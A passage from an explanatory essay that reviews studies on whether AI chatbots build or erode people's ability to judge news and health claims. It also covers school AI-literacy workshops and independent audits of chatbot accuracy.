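The judgements people made before using the chatbot are a better test of lasting skill, since they came two weeks after the previous conversation. Accuracy on these fell by 6.8 points, with a margin of error from a 15-point loss to a 2-point gain. This makes a large improvement unlikely, unless the later items were harder and hid it, but it does not establish that people got worse. The study is therefore better evidence that this chatbot failed to teach people than that it did lasting damage.

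Participants also had little chance to learn when to doubt the chatbot, because Rani and colleagues had tested it on 55 items before the study and removed the six it got wrong. People who use a real assistant will sometimes catch its mistakes, which may encourage them to check more carefully. GPT-4o is an older model, but a newer one with the same instructions might be even more persuasive and no better at teaching.

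Research on doctors makes some loss of skill plausible. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they started using it. That study also lacked a control group, and spotting growths on a screen is quite different from judging a news source.

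### Assistants that tell and assistants that ask

An assistant might teach more if it asked questions before giving an answer. If the woman asks about Dr Gómez, the assistant could reply, "Where could you check whether he is a doctor?" instead of telling her that no such doctor appears in the medical register. This is slower, but she could check the next doctor the same way.

Rani and colleagues found some support for this in their participants' conversations. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions did slightly worse on fakes while it was helping them, but better afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). In MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Danry said that assistants that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at helping people learn.

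But the researchers did not assign some people to a chatbot that asked questions and others to one that gave answers. The chatbot adapted to each person, reinforcing correct answers and arguing against wrong ones, so better judges may simply have had different conversations. Guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with how well people did before using the chatbot each day. The researchers also looked at up to 21 conversational strategies, so some correlations would seem significant by chance. Not every kind of question went with better results, since people did worse afterwards if the chatbot had asked how confident they were.

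Bink and colleagues did test an assistant that asks questions. A third group in their search experiment saw the same misleading AI summary as the second group, but could also talk to this assistant, a chatbot that taught lateral reading and SIFT. It suggested ways to check sources and refused to answer the medical question.

Of this group, 52.2% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who had only the misleading summary. That 9-point difference could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. The group also scored nearly 14 points lower than the group with ordinary search results, though Bink and colleagues describe the two results as matching. The gap would have passed the usual test of statistical significance, but not the stricter one they chose because they were testing four hypotheses.

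The chatbot seems to have taken up time that people could have spent checking. They talked to it for about three minutes on average, and only 42% opened any search results. Many wanted an answer and found the chatbot's questions annoying. One wrote, "if i knew that i wouldnt need you". Others appreciated being made to think. The experiment ended after a single question, so it cannot show whether anyone would have checked the next claim better on their own.

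An assistant could combine the two approaches by giving an answer and then showing the user how to confirm it in one step, such as opening the medical register. To find out whether this teaches users anything, researchers would need to randomly assign people to different assistants and test them weeks later without AI.

### Lessons in using AI

Schools can also teach pupils to question an assistant. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop covered how AI models generate text and why they make mistakes, and pupils practised improving their questions and judging the answers. Two days later, 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Of these, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not.

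For each problem, the researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot. Half of these questions left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete questions, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Their final answers were only slightly better, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

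The researchers assigned whole classes to groups according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. More importantly for source evaluation, the workshop did not cover checking facts against other sources or recognising sycophancy. Pupils could use the chatbot throughout the test, so the test measured how well they used AI rather than how well they could manage without it.

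Asking better questions does not necessarily make people better at rejecting wrong answers. A 2025 study by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru, cited by Clerc and colleagues, found that a short AI-literacy lesson did not reduce students' over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

### Keeping the skill or choosing a delegate

Whether a person's loss of skill matters depends partly on how often she asks for help. If her unaided accuracy falls from 70% to 55% and her assistant is right 90% of the time, she must ask it about at least 43% of the claims she sees to be as accurate as before. Few people scrolling through a feed would do that. She could ask less often if she were good at picking out doubtful claims, but that is part of the skill she is losing.

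The MIT participants judged each claim themselves before asking the AI system, but there was no sign that this practice made them better at judging claims.

Anyone who relies on an assistant also has to choose one, and assistants can differ widely in accuracy. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Claude repeated false claims 10% of the time and Gemini 17%, according to The Decoder. Perplexity did so almost half the time, though it had debunked every claim a year earlier. An assistant's country of origin may matter for some subjects. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time.

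She would struggle to compare assistants by herself. To reliably distinguish one that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 85% of the time, she would need to ask each about 140 questions whose answers she already knew. Professional testers can do this for her. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how its staff asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The answers were mostly accurate, but some were out of date or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Full Fact plans further reports over the next year.

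To use such a report, she has to decide whether to trust Full Fact, so choosing an assistant also requires her to evaluate a source. This is like a novice's choice between experts, but harder, because a company can replace a model overnight and keep its name. However, she would need to make this choice only occasionally, and it would affect thousands of answers. She also has far more evidence about assistants than about Dr Gómez, because millions of people use the same few assistants and independent organisations publish the assistants' mistakes.
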